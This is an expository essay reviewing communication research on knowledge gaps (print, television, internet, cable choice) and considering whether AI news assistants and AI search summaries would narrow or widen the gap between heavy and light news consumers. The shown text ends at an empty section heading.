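# AI assistants and the knowledge gap between heavy and light news consumers

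## What a knowledge gap is and how a news source can change it

People who follow the news closely tend to know more about public affairs than people who do not. Communication researchers call such a difference between groups a knowledge gap, and for more than fifty years they have studied when new media widen or narrow it. The source of the news matters as well as the amount. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*, found that people who used traditional news media, particularly public broadcasters, were generally better informed. People who got news through social media and messaging apps typically knew less and held more false beliefs.

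People now also get news from AI assistants, which are chatbots or similar systems, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. An assistant can explain a court ruling in simple words, shorten a long article and, unlike a newspaper, answer follow-up questions. Since this makes news easier to get and understand, one might expect light news consumers, who get little or no news, to benefit most. Heavy news consumers, who get news many times a day, have less left to learn and need less help.

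Earlier media give reason to doubt that easier access to news narrows the knowledge gap. *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) pooled studies of knowledge gaps from 1966 to 2018 and concluded that television kept the gap between more and less educated people roughly as it was, while print and especially online media appeared to increase it. The internet made news cheaper and easier to find, but the people who gained most were often those who already knew the most. Whether AI assistants will repeat that pattern depends on who uses them for news, what those people learn, and what they stop reading or watching as a result.

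### The 1970 hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. It holds that as the "infusion of mass media information into a social system" increases, groups of higher socioeconomic status "tend to acquire this information at a faster rate" than groups of lower status, so the gap between them "tends to increase rather than decrease". The paper used education as its measure of status, and most later researchers did the same.

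Tichenor and colleagues hypothesised that less educated people also learn from the news, but more slowly than better educated people, and do not come to know less in absolute terms. They put the hypothesis in two testable forms. Over time, better educated people should learn about a heavily publicised topic faster than less educated people. At any one moment, education should predict knowledge more strongly for topics with a lot of coverage than for topics with little.

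"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" limits its claim about knowledge gaps to public affairs and science news of fairly general appeal. The gap is not expected for sports or lawn care, where interest depends on things other than schooling. The paper also assumes that people do not lose knowledge during the period studied. That assumption is reasonable when coverage of a topic is growing, but weaker when people replace one news source with another, because somebody who drops a newspaper for a chatbot may end up knowing less about current events than before. The paper examines one case of a lost news source, a newspaper strike, and reports a smaller knowledge gap in the town without its papers than in a neighbouring town that still had them.

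They gave five reasons why a gap should appear and grow:

1. Communication skills. People with more schooling usually read and understand better.
2. Prior knowledge. People who already know something about a topic notice it when it comes up in the news, and they find it easier to follow.
3. Social contact. Educated people tend to move in wider circles, which gives them more chances to discuss public affairs.
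4. Selective exposure, acceptance and retention. People choose what to read and watch, and education predicts that choice well. They also tend to interpret and remember things in ways that fit what they already believe.
5. The nature of the medium. In 1970 most public affairs news was in print, which higher-status people read more and which publishers shaped to their tastes. Newspapers also dropped a topic once it stopped being new, without the repetition that helps other people to learn it.

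An AI assistant can address some of these causes better than others. It can make up for weak reading skills by putting a story in simpler words, and it can supply missing background. Unlike the newspaper of 1970, it can also answer questions about a topic months after journalists have moved on. It does less to counter selective exposure, because it mostly answers the questions people ask. Somebody with no interest in a pension reform will not hear about it that way. Prior knowledge also matters, since a person has to know that the reform exists before asking what it does.

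### Gaps by education, by interest and by amount of news

Researchers have divided the better informed from the worse informed in different ways, so findings about one gap do not necessarily apply to another.

Tichenor and colleagues studied the gap between people with more and less education. In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), Prior studied the gap between Americans who like news and those who would rather watch something else. To measure this preference, he asked survey respondents to rank their favourite television genres from a list of ten and recorded where they placed news. He argued that cable television and the internet offered so much more choice that lack of motivation had become a bigger obstacle to being informed than lack of skill or money. Prior called the resulting gaps self-imposed, because people leave the news for entertainment they like better, and he expected them to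 eclipse gaps based on status as access to new media became cheap.

Prior used the distinction to explain why he expected more television channels to widen the knowledge gap, even though several studies had described television as a "knowledge leveler" because its news takes less effort to follow than print. He argued that television news narrows the gap among the people who watch it, but that having more channels widens the gap in the population as a whole because uninterested people can stop watching the news. An AI assistant could easily have both effects. If it explains the news well, its less educated users may catch up with its more educated users, while people who never ask it about the news fall further behind both groups.

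Van Aelst and colleagues examined differences by type and amount of news use, which come closest to the gap between heavy and light news consumers. That gap only partly overlaps with the other two. An engineer with two degrees and small children may be a light news consumer, and a retired bus driver a heavy one. The gap by amount of news is the hardest to interpret. Heavy consumers know more partly because they learn from the news, and partly because people who already know and care about politics seek out more of it. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these two effects, so the gap it measures probably overstates how much people learn from the news.

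### Using little news and avoiding it

Light news consumers differ from news avoiders, although much of the literature uses one term for both. Van Aelst and colleagues define news avoiders as people who seldom or never follow the news, while other researchers reserve the term for people who deliberately stay away from it. In *I Do Not (Want To) Know!*, Betakova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2025) distinguished between the two and found that only a small minority of Austrians combined low news consumption with high intentional avoidance.

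In Dutch survey data, low news use and news avoidance are only loosely connected. For *The news avoidance paradox?* (2025), Vliegenthart, de Bruin and colleagues asked 2,798 people how often they used each of 24 news sources and whether they ever avoided the news, then sorted them into nine types of news user. The "minimalists", who used little of anything, made up more than a fifth of the sample. A third of them avoided the news regularly or almost always, about twice the share in the whole sample. But one minimalist in five never avoided the news; these people just don't come across much of it, or don't bother with it. Three in ten of the "omnivores", who used nearly every kind of source a lot, also avoided the news regularly or almost always. That last figure is based on fewer than fifty people and could be well off, but the finding that every group included some avoiders is much more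 secure.

The reasons for low news consumption and deliberate avoidance also differ, which affects how AI could help. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, which draws on a 2024 survey of German internet users, links low consumption to low interest in politics, low trust in the media and a taste for entertainment, all of which tend to be stable. Deliberate avoidance is more often a temporary break from news that a person finds upsetting or overwhelming. An avoider might therefore welcome an assistant that gives a short digest and leaves out war coverage. For a person with little interest in politics, the paper argues, typing a question takes more effort than skimming a news site, and phrasing the question requires some prior knowledge.

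### Three ways that AI delivers news

How much a person has to do depends on the form in which AI delivers the news.

In the most familiar form, a person asks a chatbot a question. They may ask for the day's headlines, but the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) lists follow-up questions as the most common news use across the 45 markets in its survey. Someone who asks a follow-up question has already come across the story somewhere.

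People can also have AI summarise an article by pasting it into a chatbot or pressing a button in the browser. This takes less thought than asking a good question, but they must first have found the article and wanted to know what it says. Such summaries therefore save time for people who already read news but do little for those who never open an article.

In the third form, people see AI output without asking for it. Search engines such as Google, Bing and South Korea's Naver now place AI summaries among their results, so a person who searches for the price of petrol may read two sentences about a conflict in the Gulf. Researchers use the term "incidental exposure" for coming across news while doing something else. According to the Reuters Institute, Google disables its summaries, called AI Overviews, for certain queries about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead.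 British users did get them for searches about the background to the news. This form therefore takes the least effort from light news consumers but may leave out the latest events.

### An accounting rule for knowledge gaps

A simple rule brings these considerations together. For any group of people,

change in knowledge = U × L − R

where U is the amount of news the group gets through AI, L is what its members learn from each unit of that news, and R is the learning they lose because AI has replaced other news. U reflects selection, meaning whether and how much people come into contact with news. L reflects processing, or how much they take in from what reaches them. R is the cost of displacement: an article that somebody would have read, and now does not, would have taught them something.

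The gap between heavy and light consumers changes by the difference between the two results:

change in gap = (U × L − R) for heavy consumers − (U × L − R) for light consumers

If AI replaces nothing, so that R is zero for both groups, and heavy consumers get five times as much news through AI as light consumers do, the gap narrows only when light consumers learn more than five times as much from each item as heavy consumers do. Better explanations would have to help light consumers a great deal to make up for such a difference in use.

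In this made-up example, heavy news consumers score 60 out of 100 on a current affairs test and light consumers score 30. U is the number of news stories, and L is the number of points gained per story.

| Case | Group | U | L | R | Change | New score | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | Heavy | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | +4 | 64 | 32 |
| | Light | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2 | 32 | |
| Levelling down | Heavy | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | −3 | 57 | 27 |
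| | Light | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 30 | |
| Levelling up | Heavy | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | +4 | 64 | 28 |
| | Light | 6 | 1 | 0 | +6 | 36 | |

In the first case, light consumers learn twice as much from each story as heavy consumers do, and both groups end up better informed. The gap still grows from 30 points to 32 because heavy consumers get five times as many stories.

The second case keeps every U and L the same and changes only what AI replaces. Heavy consumers have given up long articles that taught them a good deal, and they now know less. Light consumers have given up an occasional bulletin, and what they learn from AI exactly makes up for the loss. The gap shrinks to 27 points only because the better informed know less, which is called levelling down.

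In the third case, unrequested summaries raise the number of stories that reach light consumers from two to six. Light consumers gain more than heavy consumers do, so the gap narrows by levelling up. It ends at 28 points, one point wider than after levelling down. Anyone who judged the two outcomes by the gap alone would prefer the one in which people know less, so the level of knowledge in each group has to be considered too.

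R is likely to be larger for heavy consumers, since people can only lose learning from news they were using. Displacement alone therefore tends to narrow the gap, but it does so by reducing what heavy consumers learn. Light consumers could also lose a large part of what they know if most of it comes from a few chance encounters with the news and those encounters stop.

Studies of earlier media disagree about whether U or L does more to produce gaps. Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, combined surveys with records of what 874 people in Switzerland and Germany did online at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Less educated participants saw less news about the virus and knew less about its origin, though no less about its severity. They learned more than the better educated from the COVID-19 news they did see, so the gap came from U. Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues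 (2026), in *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, found nearly the opposite in a German field experiment. They encouraged some participants, with words or with money, to search online for information about child support, the energy transition and cannabis legalisation. The encouragement made U roughly equal, but people with more education or more civic knowledge still gained most of the knowledge, so the difference came from L.

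The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Wirz and colleagues tracked news that people encountered without having to do much of the work of finding it. Ulloa and colleagues asked people to sort through search results, and their exploratory analysis suggests that better educated participants did this more effectively. An assistant that does the sorting might remove some of that advantage, but it would close the gap only if it helped light consumers more than heavy ones. *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* (Leeper, 2020) reports an experiment on the crisis in Syria in which people who prefer news and people who prefer other content learned about equally from coverage. If both groups learn equally from each story, the gap stays the same when they see the same number of stories and grows when heavy consumers see more.

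L can also be negative, if a reader believes a wrong AI answer. Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, expects this to be the source of the new inequality. He argues that because almost anyone can now open a chatbot, access matters less than the ability to judge its answers, and that people with more education are more likely to question an answer or compare it with another source. Morisco offers no data, and he moves too quickly from access to use, since many people who could ask a chatbot about the news never will. But among those who do ask, the same error rate could still do more damage to the people who know least, because they have the least knowledge to check an answer against.

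## What print, television and the internet did to knowledge gaps

Tichenor and colleagues supported the knowledge gap hypothesis with evidence from opinion polls, a newspaper strike and their own experiment, though each source has weaknesses. Later researchers who compared newspapers, television and the internet found that the effect depends on the medium, but they disagree about how.

### The evidence of 1970

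The best-known of these data come from the American Institute of Public Opinion, which ran the Gallup poll. In 1949, 1954, 1959 and 1965 it asked Americans whether they expected people to reach the Moon in the foreseeable future. The share who did rose from under 20% to over 80% among college-educated respondents, but only to 38% among those with just a primary education. Science had meanwhile become a bigger part of the news. In a 1958 survey of 240 newspaper editors, more than nine in ten said they had increased the space they gave it.

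This is weaker evidence of a knowledge gap than it looks. It was reasonable for Americans in 1949 to doubt that anybody would reach the Moon within twenty years, and the news could not yet have told them the answer. Pollsters also changed the question, asking about the next fifty years in 1954 and the next twenty in the other polls. Nobody measured how much the respondents had read or heard about space, and the college-educated group of 1965 contained more young people than that of 1949. Tichenor and colleagues accepted that many things besides media coverage might have contributed, but they thought it important that the gap had not closed.

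News that spreads within two days leaves less time for such changes. Tichenor and colleagues cite a study of two events in 1964, the fall of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and a scandal over Walter Jenkins, an aide to President Lyndon Johnson. Better-educated people heard of both sooner, and the gap in awareness widened over those two days.

A newspaper strike in 1959 made it possible to study the knowledge gap when people had less news. Merrill Samuelson gave an 11-question current events test to people in a town whose papers had been on strike for a week and to people in a nearby town whose paper was still coming out. In the strike town, people with a college education averaged 4.51 correct answers and people with a high school education 4.07, a gap of 0.44. In the other town, the averages were 5.46 and 4.38, a gap of 1.08.

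The gap was smaller in the strike town mainly because college-educated people there knew less. They scored 0.95 below their counterparts in the other town, while people with a high school education scored only 0.31 below theirs. If the strike caused these differences, it narrowed the gap by lowering scores in both groups. But Samuelson had no scores from before the strike, and the town that kept its paper was smaller, less industrial and better off. Only 40 people with a high school education took the test there. The strike is also an imperfect guide to what happens when people replace a newspaper with a chatbot, because the townspeople had had only a week to find a substitute.

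For their own experiment in April 1968, Tichenor and colleagues had interviewers show each of 600 people in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area two science articles from local newspapers. After reading each article, people said what they remembered of it. The scientists and other sources quoted in the articles then rated each statement for accuracy, and a reader's score was the number of statements they rated as more accurate than not. A topic counted as heavily publicised if it had appeared on local front pages at least twice in the previous year, or at least four times if it was a social science topic.

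In all four comparisons, education mattered more for understanding articles on heavily publicised topics than articles on other topics, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference was widest among people who read a social science article second. For them, the correlation between education and understanding, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly, was 0.28 for heavily publicised topics and 0.12 for the others. But each figure comes from fewer than a hundred people, so a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

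The experiment is still useful because everybody read the articles they were handed, so education could affect only how much they learned from the news, not whether they came across it. Education probably mattered more for familiar topics because better educated readers already knew something about them.

### Motivation, usefulness and ceilings

In *Deficits, Differences, and Ceilings* (1977), James Ettema and Gerald Kline thought that people of different status might simply want and need different information, whereas Tichenor and colleagues had explained the gap largely by what less educated people lack, such as reading skill and background knowledge. Their revised hypothesis was that as coverage of a topic grows, people with a motive to learn about it, or a use for what they learn, gain knowledge faster than people with neither.

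On this view, a gap by education appears where better educated people have more interest in a topic or more use for it, and it can narrow or even reverse where they don't. Tichenor and colleagues saw an early sign of the knowledge gap in a campaign to inform adults in Cincinnati about the United Nations. The campaign mostly reached better educated people, while older and less educated people virtually ignored it. If Ettema and Kline are right, many of those who ignored it probably had little reason to care about the United Nations. A campaign about bus fares or unemployment benefit might well have reached different people.

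The revision is harder to test than the original. If researchers infer motivation from whether people learned, the hypothesis can never be wrong, so they have to measure motivation separately, as Prior did when he asked people to rank television genres. Another weakness is that people do not always know what would be useful to them. Someone who never follows the news may not find out that a new law entitles them to a grant.

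Ettema and Kline also pointed to ceiling effects, where a gap can narrow because the better informed have nothing left to learn. Suppose 80% of heavy news consumers and 30% of light ones know that the government has raised the retirement age. Further coverage can add at most 20 points among heavy consumers but up to 70 among light ones, so the gap has to shrink if the story runs long enough.

Ceilings arise in several ways. There may be only one fact to learn, such as whether people have landed on the Moon. The media may report only the outline of a story, so even the most attentive readers cannot learn more than that. People may decide that they know enough. The test may also be too easy, so that well-informed people get full marks and anything more they learn goes unmeasured. The gap in scores then narrows, while the gap in knowledge may still be growing.

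Tichenor and colleagues had already acknowledged that some facts eventually reach everybody, and had no doubt that the Moon landing of July 1969 was one of them. But they thought such facts were exceptions, because the media usually lose interest in a topic before less educated people catch up. They noted that the press virtually ignored satellites once astronauts had gone into orbit.

### Newspapers against television

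Many studies after 1970 relied on people's own reports of how much news they used and did not examine what the media had published. Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen (2006), in *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*, examined both what Americans knew and what the news had told them. They used 41 national surveys from 1992 to 2003, each with a question about a recent development, such as a health care plan or a Supreme Court ruling. They then counted how many stories in USA Today, on the CBS Evening News and on the Associated Press newswire had contained the right answer in the six weeks before each survey.

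The most educated people outscored the least educated by an average of 2 percentage points on the seven issues with the least coverage and 20 points on the seven with the most. The gap was 33 points on a question about stem cell research. It was only 7 points on how West Nile virus spreads, one of the seven most covered issues, because 90% of respondents answered correctly, which left little room for a larger gap.

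Some of the surveys asked the same people several questions about one issue. After the American states reached a settlement with the tobacco industry in 1998, the Associated Press ran only 4 stories on whether individuals could still sue. The researchers estimated that people with a high school diploma and people with postgraduate schooling had the same 23% chance of answering that question correctly. The Associated Press ran 28 stories on the industry's payments to the states, and the estimated chance of a correct answer about those was 65% for people with a high school diploma and 77% for people with postgraduate schooling. Both groups knew more about the payments, but the better educated gained more from the extra coverage.

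Jerit and colleagues then estimated how newspaper and television coverage affected the gap across all 41 surveys. The table gives the estimated chance, in per cent, that an otherwise typical person answers correctly.

| Coverage of the issue | High school diploma | Postgraduate schooling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, least | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Newspaper, most | 48 | 69 | 21 |
| Television, least | 25 | 36 | 11 |
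| Television, most | 46 | 60 | 14 |

Newspaper coverage widened the knowledge gap between people with more and less education from 8 percentage points to 21. Television coverage widened it by only 3 points, a change too small to distinguish from none. Relative to where they started, people with less education gained more from television than people with more education did (84% against 67%), so television narrowed the gap in proportional terms but not in percentage points.

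Among people with less education, heavy newspaper coverage raised the chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points, slightly more than heavy television coverage did. But heavy newspaper coverage involved more stories. The most heavily covered issue in USA Today had 17 stories, while the most heavily covered issue on CBS had 7. Per story, people with less education learned more from television.

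The contrast between the two media is also less certain than it looks in the table. The estimated widening per television story was about half that per newspaper story, but the margin of error was large enough that the two could be equal. Jerit and colleagues also measured what the media published, not what each respondent read or watched. They could partly check whether people with more and less education relied on different media, because 11 of the surveys asked about people's main source of news. Accounting for this did not change the results.

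Jerit and colleagues attribute this to differences in content. USA Today was more likely than CBS to give the history, causes or consequences of an issue, which journalists usually regard as good reporting. The researchers argue that people with less education find this material hardest to digest. The two outlets did not differ significantly in how often they quoted experts.

*The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality* (Boukes and Vliegenthart, 2019) came to a different conclusion about newspapers. The researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults three times between February and July 2015. In the first survey, which 6,386 people completed, they asked how often people used particular news programmes, newspapers and news websites. In the second and third, they asked about events that had just happened, such as which government-owned bank had caused an outcry over its directors' bonuses.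 Nobody could have known these answers at the time of the first survey, so knowing them cannot have led people to follow the news more then.

People who made more use of television news, newspapers or websites tended to learn more. Less educated people gained more from television news than better educated people did, while newspapers and websites helped both groups about equally. But the effects were small. On average, people got 1.45 of the two new questions in each survey right, and those who watched a good deal more television news than average (one standard deviation) got only 0.06 more right. The extra benefit to the less educated was smaller still. When Boukes and Vliegenthart repeated the estimate with a method better suited to their uneven data, the probability of getting such a result by chance rose from 2.4% to 10%, so this is weak evidence that television narrows the knowledge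 gap. Education mattered more than any of the media, and the gap between better and less educated people grew with each survey, even after allowing for news use.

Boukes and Vliegenthart suggest that Dutch newspapers did not widen the gap as American ones did because nearly everybody in the Netherlands can now read a newspaper and benefit from it, and readers can take as much time as they need. A ceiling effect may also have contributed. If people already get about three in four of the new questions right, better educated people have little room to show that they learned more. That would make television look better at closing gaps than it is and hide any extra benefit that better educated people got from newspapers. The questions used by Jerit and colleagues varied much more in difficulty, from one that 4% of people answered correctly to the one about West Nile virus.

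Research in the United States had already found mixed support for the idea that television news helps the less educated most. In *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects*, Liu and Eveland (2005) tried to replicate earlier findings to that effect, looking at people's enjoyment of thinking and interest in the campaign as well as their education.

### News websites and social media

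The internet's effect on knowledge gaps is less certain than that of newspapers and television. Experiments can test who learns from the news when everyone has the same chance to read it. Yang and Grabe ran one with 123 South Koreans in *Knowledge acquisition gaps*. Better educated participants understood the news equally well from a newspaper or an online source. Less educated participants learned more from the newspaper, so the gap was wider online.

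In the Dutch panel, by contrast, news websites helped people with more and less education equally. Wirz and colleagues even found that less educated people learned more from online news about COVID-19. Differences in the websites may explain part of the disagreement. Boukes and Vliegenthart point out that Dutch news sites were still mostly text and largely repeated what was in print, so reading one may have been much like reading a newspaper.

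Social media makes it much easier for light news consumers to come across the news, yet it seems to teach them little. Amsalem and Zoizner (2023) pooled 76 studies with 442,136 participants in *Do people learn about politics on social media?*. Studies that observed people's ordinary use found no sign of political learning, while experiments found small gains. Experiments often put posts in front of people who might otherwise have scrolled past them, which could account for the difference.

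In the broadest recent comparison, Van Aelst and colleagues surveyed 18 countries and found that users of traditional media were better informed, while users of social media and messaging apps were less informed. They questioned 26,000 people online in May and June 2022, 1,500 in most countries. Four multiple-choice questions tested general political knowledge: who the health minister was, who led the United Nations, who led the European Commission, and which of several countries was not a member of NATO. Correct answers ranged from 35% on the United Nations question to 60.5% on the NATO question.

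Van Aelst and colleagues regard their test as a cautious one because people can learn such facts at school or years earlier. They expect news use to matter more for knowledge of day-to-day politics. But because the survey took place only once, it is better evidence of who knows more than of what any medium teaches. Van Aelst and colleagues also cite research in which people felt they were learning from social media when they were learning little. If AI answers give people the same impression, they may stop looking for other news sooner than they should.

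### The meta-analyses

A 2009 meta-analysis by Yoori Hwang and Se-Hoon Jeong combined 71 effect sizes from 46 studies to estimate the overall size of the knowledge gap. According to *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), a blog post on the results, it found a consistent, moderate correlation between education and knowledge. A moderate correlation is conventionally around 0.3. At that size, education would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in what people know, so there are plenty of well-informed people with little schooling and of badly informed graduates.

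Hwang and Jeong found that better educated people know more, but they did not find that the gap grew over time or with more publicity. Their results give little support to the central claim of the 1970 hypothesis, that the gap grows as coverage increases.

Lind and Boomgaarden concluded that television leaves the knowledge gap unchanged, while print and especially online media appear to widen it. Their conclusion about television is closer to that of Jerit and colleagues than to that of Boukes and Vliegenthart, who thought television might narrow the gap. Their conclusion about print and online media fits the American newspaper results but not the Dutch ones.

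Lind and Boomgaarden also found that better educated people know more only about topics that are not politically contested. On contested topics, people's beliefs may follow their political loyalties more than their education. An AI assistant that explains climate science in simple words may therefore do little for somebody who rejects the science for political reasons.

Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, found no general increase in the gap in the whole population across 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, as the internet spread. Online media could still have widened the gap among their users, for example if people with less education used online news too little to make much difference overall or kept watching television.

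### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies use different methods. In an experiment, the researcher decides what people read, so the results mainly show how much they take in. The results of a survey of everyday news use also depend on who chooses which medium and how closely they follow it. In the Dutch panel, for example, better educated people read more newspapers and visited more news websites, while less educated people watched more television news.

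In experiments cited by Boukes and Vliegenthart, people learned about equally from television, print and online news when the content was the same, so the form of the news may matter less than people think. But a half-hour television bulletin has room for much less than a newspaper, and Jerit and colleagues' findings on background material suggest that this difference in content is part of why television and print affect the gap differently.

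The topic matters too. The pooled results of Hwang and Jeong and of Lind and Boomgaarden combine wars, elections, health campaigns and scientific discoveries, and Ettema and Kline would expect each to interest different people. Even in the 1968 experiment, results differed between medical and social science articles. For the medical articles, publicity had the greatest effect on understanding among people with a middling education, which Tichenor and colleagues attributed to that group's great interest in health.

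The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure knowledge. Hwang and Jeong found smaller gaps in studies that asked people to state beliefs or list arguments than in studies that tested whether they knew facts. *Knowledge Gap Research* offers a plausible explanation, that education matters less when any answer gets credit than when answers have to be right. General questions, such as those in the 18-country survey, mostly measure what people have picked up over years. Questions on last month's news measure recent learning better, but researchers need new ones for each survey, and their choice of questions determines how much room the best informed have to improve.

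These differences make it unwise to rank the media precisely. The safest reading is that television has not widened the gap much, while print and online news sometimes have. None of the studies of traditional news reviewed here suggests that less educated people learned nothing from the news or would have known more without it.

### Where AI fits

AI answers have more in common with print than with television. They are mostly text, people read them at their own pace, and chatbot users choose the subject. The American newspaper results suggest that news in this form will help the better educated most, while the Dutch results suggest that it will help everybody about equally, and neither effect would close the gap.

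Unlike a newspaper, an AI assistant can simplify its text or read it aloud, which removes some of the obstacles that made print harder than television. If Jerit and colleagues are right, less educated people struggle most with the background to a story. An AI summary could leave the background out, as television often does, and people with less education might then learn the main facts more easily while everybody learned less about the causes. Or the assistant could keep the background and explain it more simply. That would be better than print or television, but only if people ask for the background or the assistant includes it anyway.

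Television had another advantage besides easy language. Boukes and Vliegenthart point out that everybody who watches a bulletin gets the same number of stories, whatever their education. Newspaper readers choose what to read, and fast readers get through more. A chatbot leaves even more to choice, so it may be as easy to follow as a bulletin but reach fewer people. AI summaries in search results are closer to television in this respect, because people see them without asking.

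AI assistants could either lower or raise the ceiling on how much people learn from the news, and so narrow or widen the gap. A three-sentence summary tells heavy news consumers little about a story they have followed for weeks, while a light consumer may learn the main point. Short summaries should therefore favour light consumers, provided they read them. Follow-up questions do the opposite, because even the most interested reader can learn only so much from a newspaper article but can question a chatbot for an hour. By removing this limit on the best informed, AI could widen the gap even if light consumers learn more than before.

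By Ettema and Kline's argument, light consumers might gain most on matters they have a reason to follow. A person who ignores politics may still ask an AI assistant whether a new energy grant applies to their flat, and learn something about public policy from the answer. The four questions in the 18-country survey would not measure that kind of learning. Researchers who want to know whether AI informs light news consumers will need to ask about such matters as well as about who runs the United Nations.

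However, most of the research compared here divides people by education rather than by how much news they follow. Plain language helps people who find newspapers hard to read more than it helps light news consumers who could read them easily but don't.

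## Media choice and why light news consumers miss the news

Many light news consumers can read a newspaper well, so difficult language cannot be the main reason they know less about public affairs. Prior looked for the reason in what else they could watch. Cable television and the internet had brought people in the United States far more political information than before, yet on average they knew no more about politics. He argued that the average had not risen because people who liked news were learning more while people who preferred entertainment were learning less.

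### When the evening news had no competition

Audience researchers thought that when there were only a few television channels, viewers first decided to watch television and then picked whichever programme they minded least. In a study from the early 1970s, 40% of respondents said they watched programmes because the channel was already on or because somebody else wanted to see them.

American networks all broadcast news in the early evening and again before the late-night shows. Viewers who wanted a comedy at dinner time could watch the news or turn the set off, and many watched the news. The three network newscasts had a combined market share of almost 90%, which Prior attributes largely to the lack of other programs.

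These reluctant viewers still learned something. In *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy?*, an earlier paper on the same argument, Prior (2001) gives the example of New Jersey residents who got their television from New York City stations. Many who had no interest in politics could name the candidates for mayor of New York, although they could not vote in that election.

Cable television let such viewers avoid the news. Prior reports in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* that by 2005 more than 85% of American households had cable or satellite television and the average viewer had about 100 channels. The broadcast networks' share of all viewing had dropped below 40%. People could now watch comedies or news at any hour, whichever they preferred.

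If Prior is right, the news audience could shrink without Americans losing interest in politics, because many of the people who left had never had much. His account also implies that a person's taste for news should make little difference to what they know when there are few channels, but a large difference when there are many.

### How much the gap grew with access

To test this, Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly selected Americans in early 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in April 2003. He used their rankings of television genres to score their preference for entertainment over news. People scored 0 if they ranked news first, 1, 2 or 3 if they ranked it second, third or fourth, 4 if they left it out of their top four, and 5 if they said they really disliked it. Only 5% ranked news first, while half scored 4.

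He then used people's preferences and media access in 2002 to predict how many of 15 political questions they would answer correctly in 2003, such as who was secretary of defence and which party controlled the Senate. The estimate took account of their education, income, age and 2002 knowledge score, among other things. With those left out, it was

score in 2003 = 0.43 × C + 0.66 × I + 0.03 × P − 0.23 × P × C − 0.22 × P × I

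where C is 1 for people with cable or satellite television and 0 for others, I is the same for home internet access, and P is the preference for entertainment, from 0 to 5.

For people with neither cable nor internet, only the 0.03 × P term is left, so moving from one end of the preference scale to the other changes their score by only 0.15 of a question. For people with both, each step towards entertainment lowers their score by 0.42 of a question, so the two ends of the scale are 2.1 questions apart. The table shows the estimated difference between somebody with both cable and internet and a similar person with neither.

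| Where people placed news | Share of sample | Effect of having both, in correct answers out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +1.1 |
| Second | 11% | +0.6 |
| Third | 14% | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 17% | −0.3 |
| Not in top four | 50% | −0.7 |
| Disliked | 3% | −1.2 |

The gains and losses average out to a loss of about 0.3 of a question across the whole sample. This small loss fits the puzzle Prior began with, that average knowledge barely changed while the differences between people grew.

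Preference for news or entertainment also mattered more than schooling. Among people with both cable and internet, those who most preferred news knew about 27% more than those who most preferred entertainment. The most educated knew only about 9% more than the least educated. The estimate held education and income constant, so the gap by preference does not simply reflect differences in education or income.

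In the 2001 paper, Prior tested whether education or interest in politics could replace the taste for entertainment in explaining the knowledge gap. The gap did not grow significantly with access to new media when he used either one. He was not surprised that political interest was a poor substitute, because a person can care about politics and still prefer a film.

The estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The interaction between cable and preference is barely significant at the usual level, and only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the effect runs in the predicted direction. When Prior used the 2002 answers alone, the gap was smaller. The first knowledge test had only 12 questions, so it must have missed some of what people already knew, and the estimated gap may include differences that existed before 2002.

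Older surveys gave mixed support. In national election surveys from 1996 and 2000, people with cable who strongly preferred entertainment knew roughly 20% less than those with cable who preferred news. Internet access made no significant difference. Prior had to infer preferences from a few programmes, such as *Jeopardy* and *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*, so these surveys are a rough test.

The 2001 paper used the same kind of data and found only half of the predicted pattern. Entertainment fans with cable and internet knew less than those without, but news fans with access knew no more than other news fans. The evidence for knowledge losses among entertainment fans is therefore stronger than the evidence for gains among news fans.

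### Whether other countries followed

The American evidence may not apply everywhere. Haugsgjerd and colleagues looked for the same development in 18 democracies over a period when internet use rose from 7% to more than 80% of the population. They scored people on how closely their placement of the parties from left to right matched that of experts. For each country, they then calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if everybody knows the same amount and 1 if one person has all the knowledge.

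In most countries inequality in knowledge hardly changed, and in France and Germany it fell because the least informed fifth of people came to know more. The clearest exception was the United States, where inequality started high and kept rising, mainly because the least informed fifth came to know considerably less, as Prior would predict. But answers to a set of factual questions showed no growing gap between more and less educated Americans.

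This is strong evidence against a general law that more choice widens knowledge gaps, but weaker evidence against the argument about preferences, because Haugsgjerd and colleagues did not measure who preferred entertainment. For most countries they could only compare people by education. In Norway they could also compare people by political interest, and neither education nor interest became a better predictor of knowledge between 1997 and 2017. But Prior had found that political interest was a poor substitute for a measure of people's taste for entertainment.

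Haugsgjerd and colleagues explain the stability by pointing out that people return to a few familiar sites rather than searching the whole internet for what they like best. Many of these sites also attract people with quite different tastes, and on social media people see news that acquaintances have shared. On this account, the people who used to sit through the evening news still come across news by accident elsewhere.

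Researchers also disagree about whether light news consumers have become more common. Van Aelst and colleagues cite several studies that found an increase. Haugsgjerd and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, partly because many studies measured news use in only one or two media and so could not show whether people who gave up television news had replaced it with another source.

### Selection or processing

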